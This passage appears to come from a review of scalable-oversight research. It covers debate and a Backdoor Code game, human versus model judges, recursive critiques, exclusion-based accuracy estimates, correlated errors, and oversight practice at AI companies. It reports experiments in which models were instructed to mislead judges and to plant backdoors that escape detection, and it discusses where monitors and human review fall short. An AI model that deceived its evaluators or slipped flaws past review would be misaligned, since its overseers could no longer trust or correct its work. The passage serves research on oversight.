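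The trends within the games are somewhat more encouraging than the headline figures. In Debate, judges improved with general ability on three of the four question sets, while debaters' success at misleading them stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection.

All the players were models, so none of this is evidence about people. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, which may produce less effective deception than training would, and they note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a human. However, people won't become more capable as models do. A chain of AI overseers benefits if judges improve with general ability, but a person at the start of the chain has to rely on better assistance.

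### Can weak models stand in for people?

Engels and colleagues based their debates on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which Kenton and colleagues (2024) also used weaker models as judges. Using models instead of people as judges saves a lot of money and lets researchers try many more set-ups, but it relies on the assumption that a weak model fails in the same ways as a person.

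Experiments with people give conflicting evidence on whether weaker models can stand in for human judges. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to convince a small verifier, and people then found its correct solutions easier to judge, so the small model was a useful substitute. Carro and colleagues found that people improved after reading debates but that weaker models did not improve consistently. This difference is not very surprising, because a small model may have read far more law than a lay judge but reason less well, so debate could help one and not the other. Results with model judges are therefore good for choosing which methods to test on people, but they are a poor substitute for testing on people.

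### Critiques of critiques

In recursive self-critiquing, one model criticises another's critique, a third criticises that, and so on, in the hope that each step is easier to judge than the one before. For example, one model might write a long contract, and a second might object that clause 12 contradicts clause 3. A third might reply that clause 3 applies only to leases. The person then has to read only one sentence of clause 3, which is much easier than finding contradictions in the contract.

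The chain works less well if judging the last reply takes as much expertise as judging the first. A person who can't program may still be unable to judge whether a reply answers an objection about memory allocation. The chain can also end too early or go wrong in the middle, and the person can't tell which replies to distrust without going back to the original. Unlike debate, this method doesn't necessarily give any model an incentive to look for the weakest point.

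None of the experiments in the table had people judge such a chain. The nearest human evidence is mixed. People working with CriticGPT removed some of its false complaints, which is a form of criticising a critique. But a participant in Ma and colleagues' study who had agents criticise each other's work still ended up with the circular label.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

When no one can give the right answer, several people may still be able to rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a way to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

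Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says no, this rules out one wrong option. A model that has the right answer never chooses the excluded option. A model that has a wrong answer chooses it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, its accuracy is:

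*A* = (*K* − 1)·*q* − (*K* − 2)

For example, with four options and 900 exclusions, a model that picks the excluded option 30 times has *q* ≈ 0.967, so its estimated accuracy is 90%.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer. With *K* options and an accuracy of *A*, an equally precise estimate takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many exclusions as full answers. That is about 3.2 times as many with four options and 90% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues encountered this problem with a set of Japanese financial reports divided into 16 industries. Exclusions alone gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers, and produced estimates that varied widely between runs. Combining the two kinds of label gave steadier results.

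The method could also guide training. Yin and colleagues used exclusions to score automatically designed AI workflows, which outperformed human-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts.

No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from answer keys, so every exclusion was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula multiplies their effect. If 2% of exclusions wrongly rule out the right answer, a perfect model with four options gets an estimated accuracy of 94%. For a strong model, that six-point error could be larger than the true error rate. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy labels that might help. They also acknowledge that their method needs questions with a fixed list of options, though they think some open problems would fit. For instance, engineers looking for a bug could each confirm that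 it isn't in their own component.

The method estimates how often a model is right but does not correct individual answers. It could still help decide whether to have people correct them, because the condition for beating the model depends on the model's accuracy, which nobody can otherwise measure without an answer key.

### Errors shared between the assistant and the model

All these proposals work less well if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model under evaluation. In most of the experiments, the assistant and the evaluated model were the same model.

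Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincide using the coefficient *φ*, which is 0 when two parties' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The coefficient was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, and 0.41 between unassisted people and either model.

To illustrate that difference, suppose two evaluators are each wrong on 350 of 1,000 items. If their errors were unrelated, the second would be right on about 228 of the items the first got wrong. With *φ* at 0.41 this falls to 134, and with *φ* at 0.60 it falls to 91. A second model is therefore likely to correct fewer errors than its accuracy suggests, and a person who is no more accurate can correct more.

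The data come from humans, but they cover only two models and eight datasets, and the researchers had excluded tasks on which models do well. The data don't show whether the overlap grows as models improve.

People's advantage also depends on judging independently, which assistance tends to prevent. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice. Recchia and colleagues did this in both of their experiments, and people still moved towards the model's wrong answers. Asking first may not stop the model from influencing the final judgement, but it leaves a record of what the person thought independently. An organisation could send an item to someone else whenever a person first disagrees with the model and then switches to its answer.

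### Use at AI companies

It is hard to find out how much of this work AI companies use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. They make the claim in one sentence and don't describe a search.

The claim is wrong if taken broadly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their engineers use model-written code reviews every day, with a person deciding what to do about each comment. This is assisted evaluation with critiques, and a model wrote much of the code being reviewed. The claim is more plausible if it refers to debate, consultancy or recursive critiques, or to people rating training data with an assistant whose effect on their accuracy someone has measured. The CriticGPT research used ChatGPT training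 answers, but only as an experiment.

Other safeguards in use look similar but don't involve a person. OpenAI describes classifiers that monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that seems unauthorised. However, when a safety check pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before it continues. This is also a form of assisted evaluation, often by non-experts, but OpenAI gives no figures for how well users decide. According to Jain and colleagues, developers also use human judgements to evaluate the AI raters that increasingly replace people.

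The volume of work may overwhelm people before its difficulty does. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote an Anthropic employee describing days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also found that, in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Better code could partly explain the fall in comments, but reviewers may also be reading less of it.

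Relying on a model may also make people worse at checking it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. If reviewers lose skills in the same way over months of work, their correction rate will fall even if the model stays the same.

They propose testing the people instead of the output. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or code, and the people responsible have to explain it without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. This would take far less time than checking everything, and the prospect of an audit might make people read more carefully. But it only works while someone can understand the work. An engineer could also explain well how a system is meant to behave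 and still have missed the error in it.
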